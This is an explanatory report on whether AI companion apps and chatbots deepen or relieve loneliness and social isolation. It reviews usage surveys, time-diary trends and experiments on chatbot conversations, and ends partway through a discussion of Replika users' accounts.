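# AI Companions and Social Isolation: Do They Deepen or Relieve It?

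## What AI companions are, who uses them, and how isolation is measured

An AI companion is an artificial intelligence system that someone uses for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell apps made for this purpose. Some people also use general assistants this way, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which most users open for information or work but some also open when they feel low. Companions have spread while people in many rich countries spend less time together than they did twenty years ago. Researchers disagree about whether companions add to that decline, ease it, or do both, depending on the person.

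The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because researchers use the same name for different things they measure. The evidence is hard to interpret until the terms and measures are clear.

### Alone, isolated, lonely

Being alone means that nobody else is present at that moment. Social isolation means having little contact with others over weeks or months, and researchers can measure it by hours of contact, frequency of contact or the number of people seen. Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants.

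Being alone, being isolated and being lonely can each occur without the other two. A novelist who writes by herself all day and then goes home to a family she likes is alone for eight hours, but she is neither isolated nor lonely. A man who spends half a year in a crowded hostel abroad, speaks none of the local language and is content to save money is isolated, but he is rarely alone and is not lonely. A student who eats with classmates every day but thinks that none of them really knows her is lonely, but she is neither alone nor isolated.

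People like that student are common. Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes a Gallup survey of young people in 16 countries, 93% of whom had a close friend they saw in person. Yet 20% of the respondents least attached to their digital lives reported marked loneliness, as did 42% of the most attached, so most of the lonely respondents almost certainly had a friend.

The distinction between loneliness and isolation matters for AI companions because a companion could reduce loneliness while increasing isolation. For example, someone who talks to an app every evening may well feel less lonely even though he has stopped phoning his sister. A study that measured only loneliness would count this as an improvement.

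### Measuring a feeling and counting contact

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, first published in 1978. The full version has 20 items on topics such as how often a person feels left out or has somebody to turn to. Each answer, from "never" to "often", earns one to four points, for a total between 20 and 80. Large surveys often use a three-item version that covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. The word "lonely" is deliberately absent from all the items because many people dislike applying it to themselves.

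The alternative is to ask people directly how often they feel lonely. This is quick and easy to understand, but the answers reflect embarrassment as well as loneliness, and each respondent decides what "lonely" means. With only four or five possible answers, the question also misses changes too small to move someone from one answer to the next, whereas small changes can add up across 20 items. The share of people reported as lonely also depends on which answers the researcher counts. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a US survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, reports the share who feel lonely at least some of the time. By that standard, a third of the children who rarely or never used AI were lonely. Setting the cutoff at "often" would have produced a smaller but more alarming-sounding group.

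The best tool for measuring isolation across whole populations is the time diary. People are bad at estimating a "typical week", so a diary asks about a specific day instead. In the American Time Use Survey, which the US government has run since 2003, an interviewer takes each respondent through the previous day from four in the morning, recording each activity, where it happened, and who else was there. Researchers can then add up the minutes spent alone, with family, and with friends. They can also measure social participation, meaning time with others outside work and duty, such as seeing friends or attending a group.

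Diaries also have limits. They cover one day per person, which is enough to estimate a national average but not to identify isolated people. A woman who sees friends every Saturday would look friendless if the interviewer asked about a Tuesday. Diaries also record only who was physically present, so they leave out a friend on the phone. An evening with a chatbot is recorded as time alone, and because chatbots have no separate category, it can't be distinguished from other leisure time at a computer.

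Researchers who study AI users therefore tend to gather their own data by asking participants about their social contact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, sent 625 ChatGPT users short daily questionnaires on how many social interactions they had and how long they spent socialising. These questionnaires are less thorough than a diary, but they cover the same people each day.

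### What an effect of 0.1 standard deviations means

Comparing studies that use different scales requires a common unit, usually the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out a group's scores are. On the UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80, the SD tends to be roughly ten points, so about two-thirds of people score within ten points of the average. An effect of 0.1 SD is therefore about one point, the difference between answering "often" and "sometimes" on one of the scale's 20 items.

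For comparison, 0.1 SD in the height of adult men is about seven millimetres, too small a difference to notice in a friend. If a treatment lowers loneliness by 0.1 SD, a randomly chosen treated person will be less lonely than a randomly chosen untreated person about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the treatment had no effect. Effects in this field are often about this size. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found that loneliness fell by 0.10 SD, relative to a comparison group, in people who went two weeks without AI assistants.

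A change of 0.1 SD can matter. An average doesn't show how a change is distributed, so a fall of 0.1 SD could mean that everyone's score fell by that much, or that one person in ten had a fall of a full SD and the rest didn't change. Those results would mean very different things to a doctor or a parent. Small shifts also add up when they affect everyone. If loneliness follows a bell curve and the loneliest 10% of a population count as severely lonely, a rise of 0.1 SD for everyone would increase that share to nearly 12%. In a country of 50 million adults, that is close to a million more severely lonely people.

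### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Character.AI and Replika are the best-known dedicated apps. On Character.AI, people talk with characters, including ones that they or other users have written. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fictional figures, romantic partners, mentors and therapists among the characters. Replika gives each user one companion, which the user names and shapes. The companion retains details from one conversation to the next.

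General assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude don't come with a character of this kind, but users can give them one. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 28% of American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had given it a name and 16% a gender.

General assistants appear to account for most of the use, so research on dedicated companion apps alone would miss most of it. In the Elon sample, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because Elon University screened for users of systems like ChatGPT and could have missed people who use only Replika. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found a similar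 imbalance without that filter. In that survey, 44% used ChatGPT and about one in ten or fewer used Character.AI.

People also use the same app for different purposes. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with the chatbot in their own words, and again about a year later. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, 43.8% at first described it as something like a tool or an assistant, and 40.2% as a supportive companion. Nearly half described more than one kind of use at the start. In the later responses, slightly more people described a companion than a tool or an assistant.

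### How many people use AI for company

The broadest recent count comes from a survey that Gallup ran with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital and published in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the sample as more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, while Век gives it as 15,925. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion, 82% had used it to look things up, and 68% had asked it for advice. Opinions of the companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was a middling one.

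The most often cited figure for American teenagers is much higher. Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 of them, aged 13 to 17, for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a report for the children's media charity Common Sense Media. They found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily.

Adults report much less. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Emotional support is more common among adults under 30, at 1 in 5, according to another Pew chart from the same survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Three months after Pew, Elon University classified 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users".

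The smallest figure comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used an automated system to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Games and role-play made up another 0.4%, according to a summary from the United Nations University.

### Why the figures differ so much

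Estimates of the share of people who use AI companions range from 1.9% to 72%, with others at 4%, 27% and 33%. Differences in age and country explain some of this variation, but differences in definition explain more. Robb and Mann described companions to teenagers as "like digital friends or characters" that they could chat with about "anything on your mind", and told them that using ChatGPT as a companion counted. The 72% would therefore include a teenager who had talked to a character once out of curiosity. When the same teenagers were asked how they used or viewed companions, 33% chose at least one social purpose, such as practising conversation, role-play, friendship or romance, and 46% called them a tool or program. When users could give up to three reasons for using companions, fewer than a tenth said that companions helped them feel less lonely.

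In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans of the same ages a narrower set of questions. Only 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation, and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. Robb and Mann also found 12% on a comparable question about emotional or mental health support. The two surveys agree when similar questions are compared, although their overall results look very different.

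Elon's 27% can be broken down in the same way. It includes anyone who had used AI to amuse themselves, by far the most common qualifying purpose. Only 20% of the group had turned to it for companionship when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%. But nearly twice as many of the same group, 38%, agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone", which most readers would take to describe the same behaviour.

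The ChatGPT figure is a share of messages, while the others are shares of people, so they are not directly comparable. A student who sends 100 messages in a month, 98 about coursework and two about a quarrel with a friend, would be counted in a survey of people who have ever discussed a relationship with AI, but only 2% of her messages would be about one. Zhao and colleagues measured the same people both ways. About 80% of their participants had used AI for social purposes at some time, yet relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

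ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion messages a day at the time of the analysis, so even 1.9% was over 45 million a day. OpenAI now says it has more than a billion users. The count also leaves out Character.AI and Replika, and sorting messages by topic can miss why people send them. A widower who asks about soup recipes because he is lonely would probably be counted under practical guidance.

The most defensible estimate is that 4 to 5% of American adults use AI specifically for company, and perhaps twice as many use it for emotional support. The shares are higher among teenagers and people in their early twenties, though how much higher depends heavily on the survey question.

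### Displacement and complementarity

Two hypotheses about how this use affects human contact recur in the research. The displacement hypothesis is that AI use replaces contact with people, because time and attention are limited and a chatbot can remove the reason to call a friend. If it is right, people who start using a companion should see others less than they otherwise would have, and people who stop should see them more.

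The complementarity hypothesis is that AI use adds to contact with people or makes it easier, for instance by freeing time for friends or letting a shy person rehearse a difficult conversation. If this is right, people should have more human contact after they start using an AI companion, and less if it is taken away.

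## How far social participation has fallen and whether loneliness has risen with it

Displacement and complementarity are both claims about how AI companions change how much people see each other. That amount was already changing before anyone could talk to a chatbot, so judging the companions' effect requires knowing the earlier trend.

Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 35 minutes a day socialising in 2025, down from 41 minutes in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). Two decades ago the average was about 45 minutes. Pandey, in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports the steepest fall among people aged 15 to 24, from about an hour a day to 35 minutes.

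"Socialising" here covers visiting, talking in person and going to parties, but only as a person's main activity. Dinner with friends counts as eating, and watching a film at a friend's home counts as watching television. The totals therefore understate how long people spend together, but the same rule applies every year, so the fall is still informative. The 2025 figure is missing six weeks of data because interviewing stopped during that autumn's government shutdown. The gap probably matters little, since the figure is close to those for the previous four years.

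Nearly all of the fall in time spent socialising comes from people socialising on fewer days. On an average day in 2003, 40.2% of Americans socialised, compared with 30.4% in 2025, according to The News in Data's *About a quarter fewer Americans socialize on an average day*. Those who did spent a little under two hours on it in both years. If the fall were spread evenly, each person would have gone from socialising on about 12 days a month to nine. But each respondent describes only one day, so the diaries can't show whether most people gave up three days a month or a minority gave up nearly all of theirs.

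### Whom Americans see less, and which Americans

Kannan and Veazie (2022), in *US trends in social isolation, social engagement, and companionship*, used the diaries from 2003 to 2020 to find out whom Americans were spending less time with. The US health department (HHS) adapted their work into a sheet of charts, *National Trends for Social Connection*, which shows that time with friends fell the most, by 20 hours a month, or about 40 minutes a day. Time with neighbours, colleagues, acquaintances and the like fell by 10 hours a month, and time with relatives in other households by 6.5.

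Those figures end in 2020, when lockdowns kept people apart, so they exaggerate the lasting change. But Kannan and Veazie found that shared leisure and time with family at home had already been falling for years, and that the pandemic didn't speed up the decline. Young people's time with friends dropped especially sharply, and men's social contact declined faster than women's.

Most of the increase in the time American adults spent alone between 2003 and 2022 came before the pandemic. *A twenty-first century of solitude?* (Atalay, 2024) examines the roughly 11 hours a day that remain after work, sleep and grooming. The share of that time spent alone rose from 43.5% in 2003 to 48.7% in 2019, reached 50.7% in 2020 and was still 49.7% in 2022. The share spent with people from other households fell from 21.9% in 2003 to 17.3% in 2019, and to 14.3% in 2022, when most pandemic restrictions had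 ended.

Time spent alone rose more in some groups than in others. In 2003, people with no more than a high school education spent a slightly smaller share of their time alone than college graduates did. By 2019, their share was 4.7 percentage points higher than that of graduates. The share of time spent alone rose by 7.0 points in low-income households and 3.4 in high-income ones, and by 8.6 points among non-White Americans and 3.5 among White Americans.

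Atalay also found that people report less happiness during an activity when they do it alone, even when he compared two activities in the same person's day. From this, he estimated that the extra time less educated people spend alone corresponds to the drop in well-being associated with a 10 to 20% cut in household income. He rightly urges caution about this estimate, because unhappy people may also withdraw from company.

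### Britain, where much of the new solitude is work

*All by myself* (Pandya, 2026), written for the Resolution Foundation think tank, compares British time diaries from 2014-15 and 2023. In 2023, men aged 18 to 29 spent about six and a half waking hours a day alone, two hours more than in 2014-15. Women of the same age spent about five, up by an hour and a half. Women over 60 and men over 70 spent an hour to an hour and a half less time alone than the same groups did in 2014-15. Time alone rose steadily with age in 2014-15, but by 2023 it no longer did.

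Pandya's two-hour increase for young men is similar to the change reported in Voronoi's *Young Americans spend much more time alone*, from about four hours a day alone in 2010 to six in 2023. It is far larger than the rise in Atalay's average for all American adults, but Pandya includes working time, which Atalay leaves out. About an hour and a half of the two hours is paid work done alone. Across the working-age population, working from home accounts for two-thirds of the increase in solo work.

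The report is better evidence about offices than about friendship, and the change in young Britons' leisure is less dramatic. Those aged 18 to 29 spent about a quarter of an hour a day more on leisure with others in 2023 than in 2014-15, so by that measure their social participation didn't fall. It grew much less than it did for people over 60, who gained about an hour.

Friendship may still have declined. One in 20 young people in England now report having no close friends, up from one in 100 in 2014, according to *Young people five times more likely to have no friends*, a press release from IPPR, another British think tank. The two findings are compatible, since a large change among one young person in 20 would hardly move an average.

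### The sceptics

Claude Fischer, a sociologist at Berkeley, has long argued that Americans regularly and wrongly declare that friendship is dying. *The Myth of the Loneliness Epidemic* (Fischer, 2024) starts with a 1929 study of a Midwestern town whose residents believed that true friends had been more common a generation before. Similar diagnoses appeared in *The Lonely Crowd* about two decades later, in *A Nation of Strangers* in 1972, and in Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* at the end of the century.

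Past false alarms are a reason to check new ones carefully, but they aren't evidence about the diaries. Fischer's objections to the surveys are more serious. In 2006 a much-reported study found that the share of Americans with nobody to talk to about important matters had risen from 10% in 1985 to 25% in 2004. Interviewers asked people to name and describe their confidants early in the 1985 survey but near the end of the 2004 one. The task is tedious, and by that point both interviewers and respondents had reason to skip it.

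The apparent "friendship recession" may partly reflect the order of survey questions. The idea comes from a 2021 survey in which about half of Americans reported having three or fewer close friends, compared with less than a third in 1990. The 1990 question followed a few mundane ones about friends, while the 2021 question followed 34 on matters such as sharing personal feelings, which probably made people stricter about who they counted as close.

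When Fischer compared only identical questions from the same survey organisations, he found no clear change in friendlessness between 1970 and 2010. Americans entertained friends at home less but saw them more often elsewhere. However, *Transformation of social relationships in COVID-19 America* shows that the average circle of confidants remained smaller than in 1985 in every later survey up to 2022, although people may also have changed their minds about what counts as an important matter.

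Although his title doesn't suggest it, Fischer thinks that after decades of little change, several indicators point to a real drop in the 2010s, mostly among unmarried young adults. For instance, the share of Americans who often spent social evenings with friends fell sharply between 2014 and 2018.

Roth's *Social Isolation in America?* (2024) used the same diaries as Atalay but counted people who had no contact with anyone on the day they described. It found no clear rise in the 2000s or 2010s. Society Today's *A Comprehensive Look at Two Decades of Social Isolation in America (2003-2022)* puts the share at 6 to 7% of Americans, with a small increase around the 2008-09 recession and a jump to nearly 10% in the pandemic.

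Roth and Atalay can both be right, because the share of people completely cut off can stay flat while nearly everyone else spends less time with others. A man who used to spend three hours with friends on a Saturday might now have breakfast with his wife and then watch television alone until bed. His time alone has gone up by hours, but Roth wouldn't count him as cut off on either day because he had contact with someone on both.

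Sceptics also argue that the change is small. Six research teams reanalysed the diary data behind claims of a loneliness epidemic and found that time alone had risen by 24 minutes a day over 17 years, or 8.4%. They also objected that earlier studies had used misleading graphs and failed to report how small the effect was, according to Briefly's *Is the "Loneliness Epidemic" What It Seems?*, which summarises a *Psychology Today* article. The HHS charts are open to the criticism about misleading graphs because their axes don't start at zero.

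Yet the teams' number is close to other estimates. Atalay's rise of 5.2 percentage points by 2019, applied to 11 hours, comes to about 34 minutes. The two sides therefore broadly agree on the amount but disagree about whether half an hour is a lot. An extra 24 minutes a day is modest relative to all the time people spend alone, but it adds up to about 146 hours a year, or nine waking days. Socialising has fallen by only 12 minutes a day since 2003, but that was a quarter of the total. Neither "epidemic" nor "myth" seems the right word for a slow change of this size.

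### Loneliness has mostly not followed

Loneliness has mostly not become more common among older adults in the countries with the longest records. *Have Middle-Aged and Older Americans Become Lonelier?* (Surkalim, Clare and colleagues, 2023) tracked answers to a yes-or-no question about feeling lonely for much of the past week. Among Americans aged 50 and over, the share saying yes fell from 20.1% in 1998 to 15.5% in 2018. The share who said yes in three successive surveys, two years apart, fell from 4.6% to 3.6%.

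*National trends in loneliness and social isolation in older adults* found no significant change in loneliness among older adults in Sweden between 1992 and 2021, or in their isolation from 2002 onward. The pandemic made many people lonelier for a while, but loneliness among older Americans had returned to its pre-pandemic level by 2024, according to the National Poll on Healthy Aging's *Loneliness and isolation*.

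Japan is an exception to the pattern of stable loneliness. *Increasing loneliness in Japan, 1983–2023* pools four decades of studies and finds a rise in loneliness that correlates with the growing number of people living alone. The correlation is weak evidence that living alone caused the rise, because any two things that both rise over 40 years will correlate.

Young people are the other exception. Fischer, who rejects a general increase, allows that American teenagers may have become lonelier since 2010, after a couple of decades in which they reported becoming less lonely. In Britain, Pandya found that 14% of people aged 18 to 29 often feel lonely, twice the share among people in their sixties. This gap between age groups does not show that loneliness has risen, and young adults may be more willing to admit to it. Still, the evidence of growing loneliness is best for young people, who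 have also had the largest fall in socialising and use AI companions most.

People can see less of each other for 20 years without feeling lonelier if they also come to want less company. Expectations can also rise. Fischer suspects that Americans now expect more of their friends and spouses than their grandparents did, which would make people lonelier even if they had as much contact as before.

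According to Fischer, whether people report loneliness depends mainly on whether they have a spouse or partner, and much less on friends. A married woman who stops meeting her old colleagues would therefore record fewer hours of company in a time diary but might give the same answers on a loneliness questionnaire.

People can spend more time alone without becoming lonelier. American women spend about 190 minutes a day alone outside work at age 33 and about 500 at 79. But according to research described by Our World in Data, loneliness tends to fall between 50 and about 75, then rises because of bad health and the death of partners.

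Beliefs about solitude also have some influence on loneliness. In a 2024 study described in Nautilus' *Is Loneliness Really an Epidemic?* (2025), people with negative beliefs about being alone felt much lonelier after time by themselves, while those with positive beliefs felt less lonely. If beliefs have this effect, constant warnings about a loneliness epidemic could do some harm.

The lost contact may still be harmful. A person who has stopped wanting company may have nobody to drive them home from hospital, and loneliness scores don't measure that.

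### The suspected causes

Screens are the most popular explanation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that Americans spent 37 minutes a day on games and leisure computer use in 2025, up from 25 in 2015. But the time diaries behind these figures miss much of the time people spend on their phones while doing something else. Pandya estimates that young Britons' diaries record about three hours less screen time a day than other data suggest.

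But people don't always spend screen time alone. Older Britons increasingly watch screens in company, while people under 30 spend just over half of their screen time alone, about 10 percentage points more than in 2014-15. Young Britons who are online almost constantly are only three percentage points more likely to be lonely than their peers, after Pandya accounts for income, household and class. Fischer doubts that smartphones have made people more isolated, since people mostly use them to talk to friends they already see.

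Home working matters a lot in Britain, as the diaries of young men show, but it can't explain the American decline before 2020. Atalay found that the share of work time Americans spent alone hardly changed between 2010 and 2019, then rose by 15 percentage points by 2022. His main figures exclude work anyway. Home working could still have reduced social life indirectly since 2020, because people who never go to the office miss casual invitations from colleagues.

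The effect of living alone is harder to assess. Pandya calculates that changes in household size explain only 10% of the increase in young Britons' time alone. In the United States, the bigger change is in how people who live alone spend their days. *Unmarried and Increasingly Alone* (Rinderknecht, Negraia and colleagues, 2026) compared diaries of Americans aged 19 to 65 from 1965 to 2018. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, it found that unmarried people living alone had gained 118 minutes a day of solitary leisure and lost 41 minutes of leisure with others. Everyone else gained 40 minutes of solitary leisure and lost almost no shared leisure.

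The share of the sample who were unmarried and living alone also rose from 7% to 21%, alongside a long decline in couple formation. Rinderknecht and colleagues suggest that these people are the freest to choose television over company, and also depend the most on places outside the home to meet anyone. The researchers had no data that could separate choice from lack of opportunity.

Those places have been disappearing. Pandey cites a 2025 University of Colorado report on widespread closures of libraries, coffee shops and museums, and notes that churches are closing too. The closures are a plausible cause of the fall in social participation, but the direction is unclear, because cafés also close when their customers stay at home. For the young, Fischer suggests housing as a cause. The share of Americans aged 25 to 35 living with their parents rose from 10% in 2000 to 17% in 2020, and a lack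 of money and a parent at home may both discourage visitors.

Older people spend more time alone, so an ageing country becomes more solitary on average even if habits at each age stay the same. Atalay found that ageing and more digital contact each explain part of the rise in time Americans spend alone, but a substantial increase remained after he allowed for both.

### What the age-period-cohort study could separate

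In *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones*, Peng and Bauldry (2025) used 240,576 diaries from 2003 to 2022 to try to separate age, period and cohort effects in the American rise in isolation. Age effects come from growing older, period effects from changes that reach everyone at the same time, and cohort effects from habits a generation carries through life.

The effects of age, year and generation are difficult to separate because a person's age is always the year minus their year of birth. Everyone who was 25 in 2022 was born around 1997, so no survey can compare 25-year-olds in 2022 from different generations. A mixture of changes with age and differences between generations would therefore fit the diaries just as well as a steady yearly rise in time spent alone. More diaries wouldn't narrow the possibilities, which takes an assumption from outside the data. Peng and Bauldry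 assumed, based on earlier research, that people spend the least time alone at about 35.

With that assumption, they found a clear period effect. Between 2003 and 2022, time alone outside work rose by 42 minutes a day for women and 25 for men, with a slight acceleration in the mid-2010s. They describe these results as close to the unadjusted averages, but in those averages women's time alone rose by 15 minutes and men's by 44. The overall rise of about half an hour seems reliable, but the difference between men and women does not, because the adjustment reverses which sex changed more.

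Peng and Bauldry couldn't separate age from cohort nearly as well, so it is unclear whether the generation that grew up with smartphones is more solitary than earlier generations were at the same age. A period effect also doesn't identify a cause. They had no measure of phone use, and the mid-2010s brought streaming and high rents as well as phones. Their last five-year period also mixes two ordinary years with the pandemic.

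They conclude that age and cohort matter much more than period. This holds for differences between people, since a woman of 79 spends about 160 more minutes a day alone than a woman of 35. It is less useful for explaining the trend, because a gap between old and young raises average time alone only as fast as the population ages.

### When the decline began

In Rinderknecht and colleagues' diaries, which go back furthest, solitary leisure among working-age Americans averaged 58 minutes a day in 1965, 75 in 1975, 100 in 2003 and 119 in 2018. About two-thirds of the increase came before 2003. Television and video accounted for most of the total increase. Earlier diary studies found that face-to-face contact declined in Canada from 1986, Finland from 1987 and Norway from 1990.

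The share of Americans who socialised on a given day fell from 40.2% to 34.8% by 2019. It reached 29.1% in 2021 and, according to The News in Data, has stayed between 28.7% and 30.4% since. Replika launched in 2017, and Character.AI and ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI companions can't have started the decline, and American socialising has been roughly flat as they spread.

This doesn't rule out that AI companions have made things worse. Social life might otherwise have recovered after the pandemic. National time-use diaries are also too imprecise to detect an effect of the likely size. If 5% of adults used a companion and each spent half an hour less a day with other people as a result, the national average would fall by a minute and a half, which is less than its ordinary fluctuations since 2021.

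## The case that AI companions relieve loneliness

Defenders of AI companions argue that many people are lonely now, that talking to a chatbot makes them feel less lonely, and that some of them would otherwise talk to nobody. This argument doesn't require a chatbot to be as good as a friend or to reverse the long fall in social participation. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher who has led several experiments on the question, wrote in an essay in To Vima that because society is doing badly on loneliness, it should "keep an open mind on any tool that helps at all".

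### Why talking to a machine might help

The best-tested explanation is that companions make people feel heard. People feel heard when they sense that a listener has understood their thoughts and feelings and responded with attention, empathy and respect. The student who is lonely among her classmates lacks this feeling. A chatbot that remembers her exam was on Tuesday and asks how it went may give her some of it, even if she knows software wrote the question.

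Varqa Bahar of Durham University and colleagues studied 1,447 people in Britain and the United States, according to the November 2026 ResponseSource press release *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*. Users who found their companion attentive and non-judgemental had a stronger sense of belonging and higher self-esteem, and both were linked to lower loneliness. The release describes associations, though, and people who are less lonely to begin with may simply view chatbots more favourably.

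AI companions are also available when friends are asleep, at work or tired of hearing about the same problem. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, notes that constant availability and patience are scarce in human relationships because they are hard for people to provide. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, cite a programme in which trained callers phoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week. Loneliness fell over four weeks, but every conversation needed a human caller. A chatbot can hold many conversations at once, at any hour, for very little money.

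People may also tell a chatbot things they would hide from anyone they know. In an experiment that Grohol describes, participants knew whether their interviewer was a computer or a human, and they reported more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress to the computer. Interviewees in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* described relief at not having to worry about being judged or being a burden. A man who has lost his job and can't face telling his wife could tell an app that evening. Neither source shows whether he would then find it easier to tell her or feel less need to.

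Some also hope that people will use companions to practise difficult conversations. De Freitas's essay gives the example of an app playing the user's partner. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) drew on interviews with 15 users, who described this kind of rehearsal as well as over-reliance and withdrawal. The evidence for rehearsal is thin, because it consists mostly of users' own accounts and doesn't establish that the real conversations went better. De Freitas himself warned that companions seldom disagree with users, which could make it harder for them to learn to handle disagreement, according to Sasin's report of a seminar he gave, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025).

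The last argument concerns people who would otherwise have no company. *Replika in the Metaverse* recounts an interview in which Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, defended relationships with the app partly by pointing to users with disabilities who need connection. For a woman of 85 who has outlived her friends and can't manage the stairs, an hour with an AI companion probably replaces an hour of television rather than time with a friend, so it doesn't matter much to her if the companion is worse than a friend would be.

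### The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues

De Freitas and colleagues first collected about 47,000 App Store reviews of ChatGPT and five companion apps, and trained a language model to find the reviews that mentioned loneliness. These made up 19.5% of reviews for Replika, between 1.4% and 5.4% for the other companions, and 0.4% for ChatGPT. Replika reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave it 4.7 stars on average, compared with 4.0 from the rest. Reviewers who mentioned loneliness also gave higher average ratings to each of the other five apps.

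The reviews show that some people use companions because they are lonely and like the result. One reviewer of Cleverbot, an older chatbot, wrote, "It's only fun for lonely people but it's fun". As the researchers acknowledge, the reviews can't show that the apps relieve loneliness, because lonely people may give higher ratings to anything that talks to them.

The researchers then ran an experiment in April 2023 with 601 Americans recruited online, who were assigned to spend 15 minutes chatting with a bot named Jessie, chatting with another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with Jessie after being told that it was human, and the researchers kept only the 37% who believed this in their analysis. Participants rated their loneliness before and after on a three-item UCLA scale, scored from 0 to 100.

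| Activity for 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −0.25 |
| Chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −0.30 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +0.15 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a person did, and participants felt less lonely after using it than they had predicted. De Freitas's essay reports the drops in loneliness as 20 percentage points for the chatbot and 19 for the person, but the paper's averages show drops of 20% and 19% from the starting scores, or about seven points each on the 100-point scale.

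The "person" in this comparison was another paid participant, matched at random and typing for 15 minutes, so the result shows that the chatbot did about as well as a stranger. Over two weeks, a stranger did better, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The groups were also small. The drop in loneliness among YouTube viewers narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger group might well have shown that videos help a little too. The researchers excluded about half of the recruits for failing a confusing question that checked whether they understood the task, but the results held when those recruits were included.

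A year later, the researchers tested repeated use. They upgraded Jessie to GPT-4, gave it a memory of earlier conversations, and had 314 people talk to it for 15 minutes a day for a week. Another 362 people only reported their loneliness each day. In the chatbot group, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 SD, and the average fell after all seven sessions. Scores after a session were also about five points lower on average than the other group's, but the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%, against 14%), but matching the two groups on demographics didn't change the findings.

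To find out which part of the conversation helped, the researchers gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 with different instructions. The first, Jessie, was caring and friendly. The second was an assistant instructed to be formal and avoid anything personal, and the third could do only arithmetic, grammar and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the third chatbot. Jessie's advantage was 0.38 standard deviations over the assistant and 0.50 over the third chatbot.

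Participants rated how heard they felt, giving Jessie an average of 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard explained at least twice as much of Jessie's advantage as the chatbot's perceived competence did. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because people gave both ratings after the conversation, and those whose mood had lifted might have rated everything about Jessie more generously. The assistant was also far colder than the ChatGPT most people know, so although the experiment shows that warmth matters, it doesn't show that people need a dedicated companion app to get it.

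These experiments all asked people how lonely they were before and after they talked to a caring chatbot, which may have made the expected answer obvious. So the researchers ran another experiment with 713 people and asked only afterwards. Those who had talked to Jessie scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who had used the limited chatbot, a difference of 0.40 SD. The limited chatbot's users scored about the same as people in the other experiments did before talking to a chatbot, so the difference doesn't seem to come from the limited chatbot annoying people.

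The final version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, adds evidence that self-disclosure and distraction alone don't explain the relief. Sasin reports that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, which also lets people unburden themselves. Confiding may help, but it seems to help more when people get a response.

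People who were lonelier at the start gained more, according to Sasin. That is encouraging if companions are meant for the lonely, but part of the difference could be a statistical artefact, because people who score unusually high on one questionnaire tend to score closer to average on the next, whatever happens in between.

### The students who credited Replika with saving their lives

The most striking claim for companions comes from a survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Stanford researchers conducted it in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 of the students, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The paper's abstract makes the somewhat weaker claim that Replika halted their suicidal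 thoughts. One student wrote that Replika had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" on at least one occasion.

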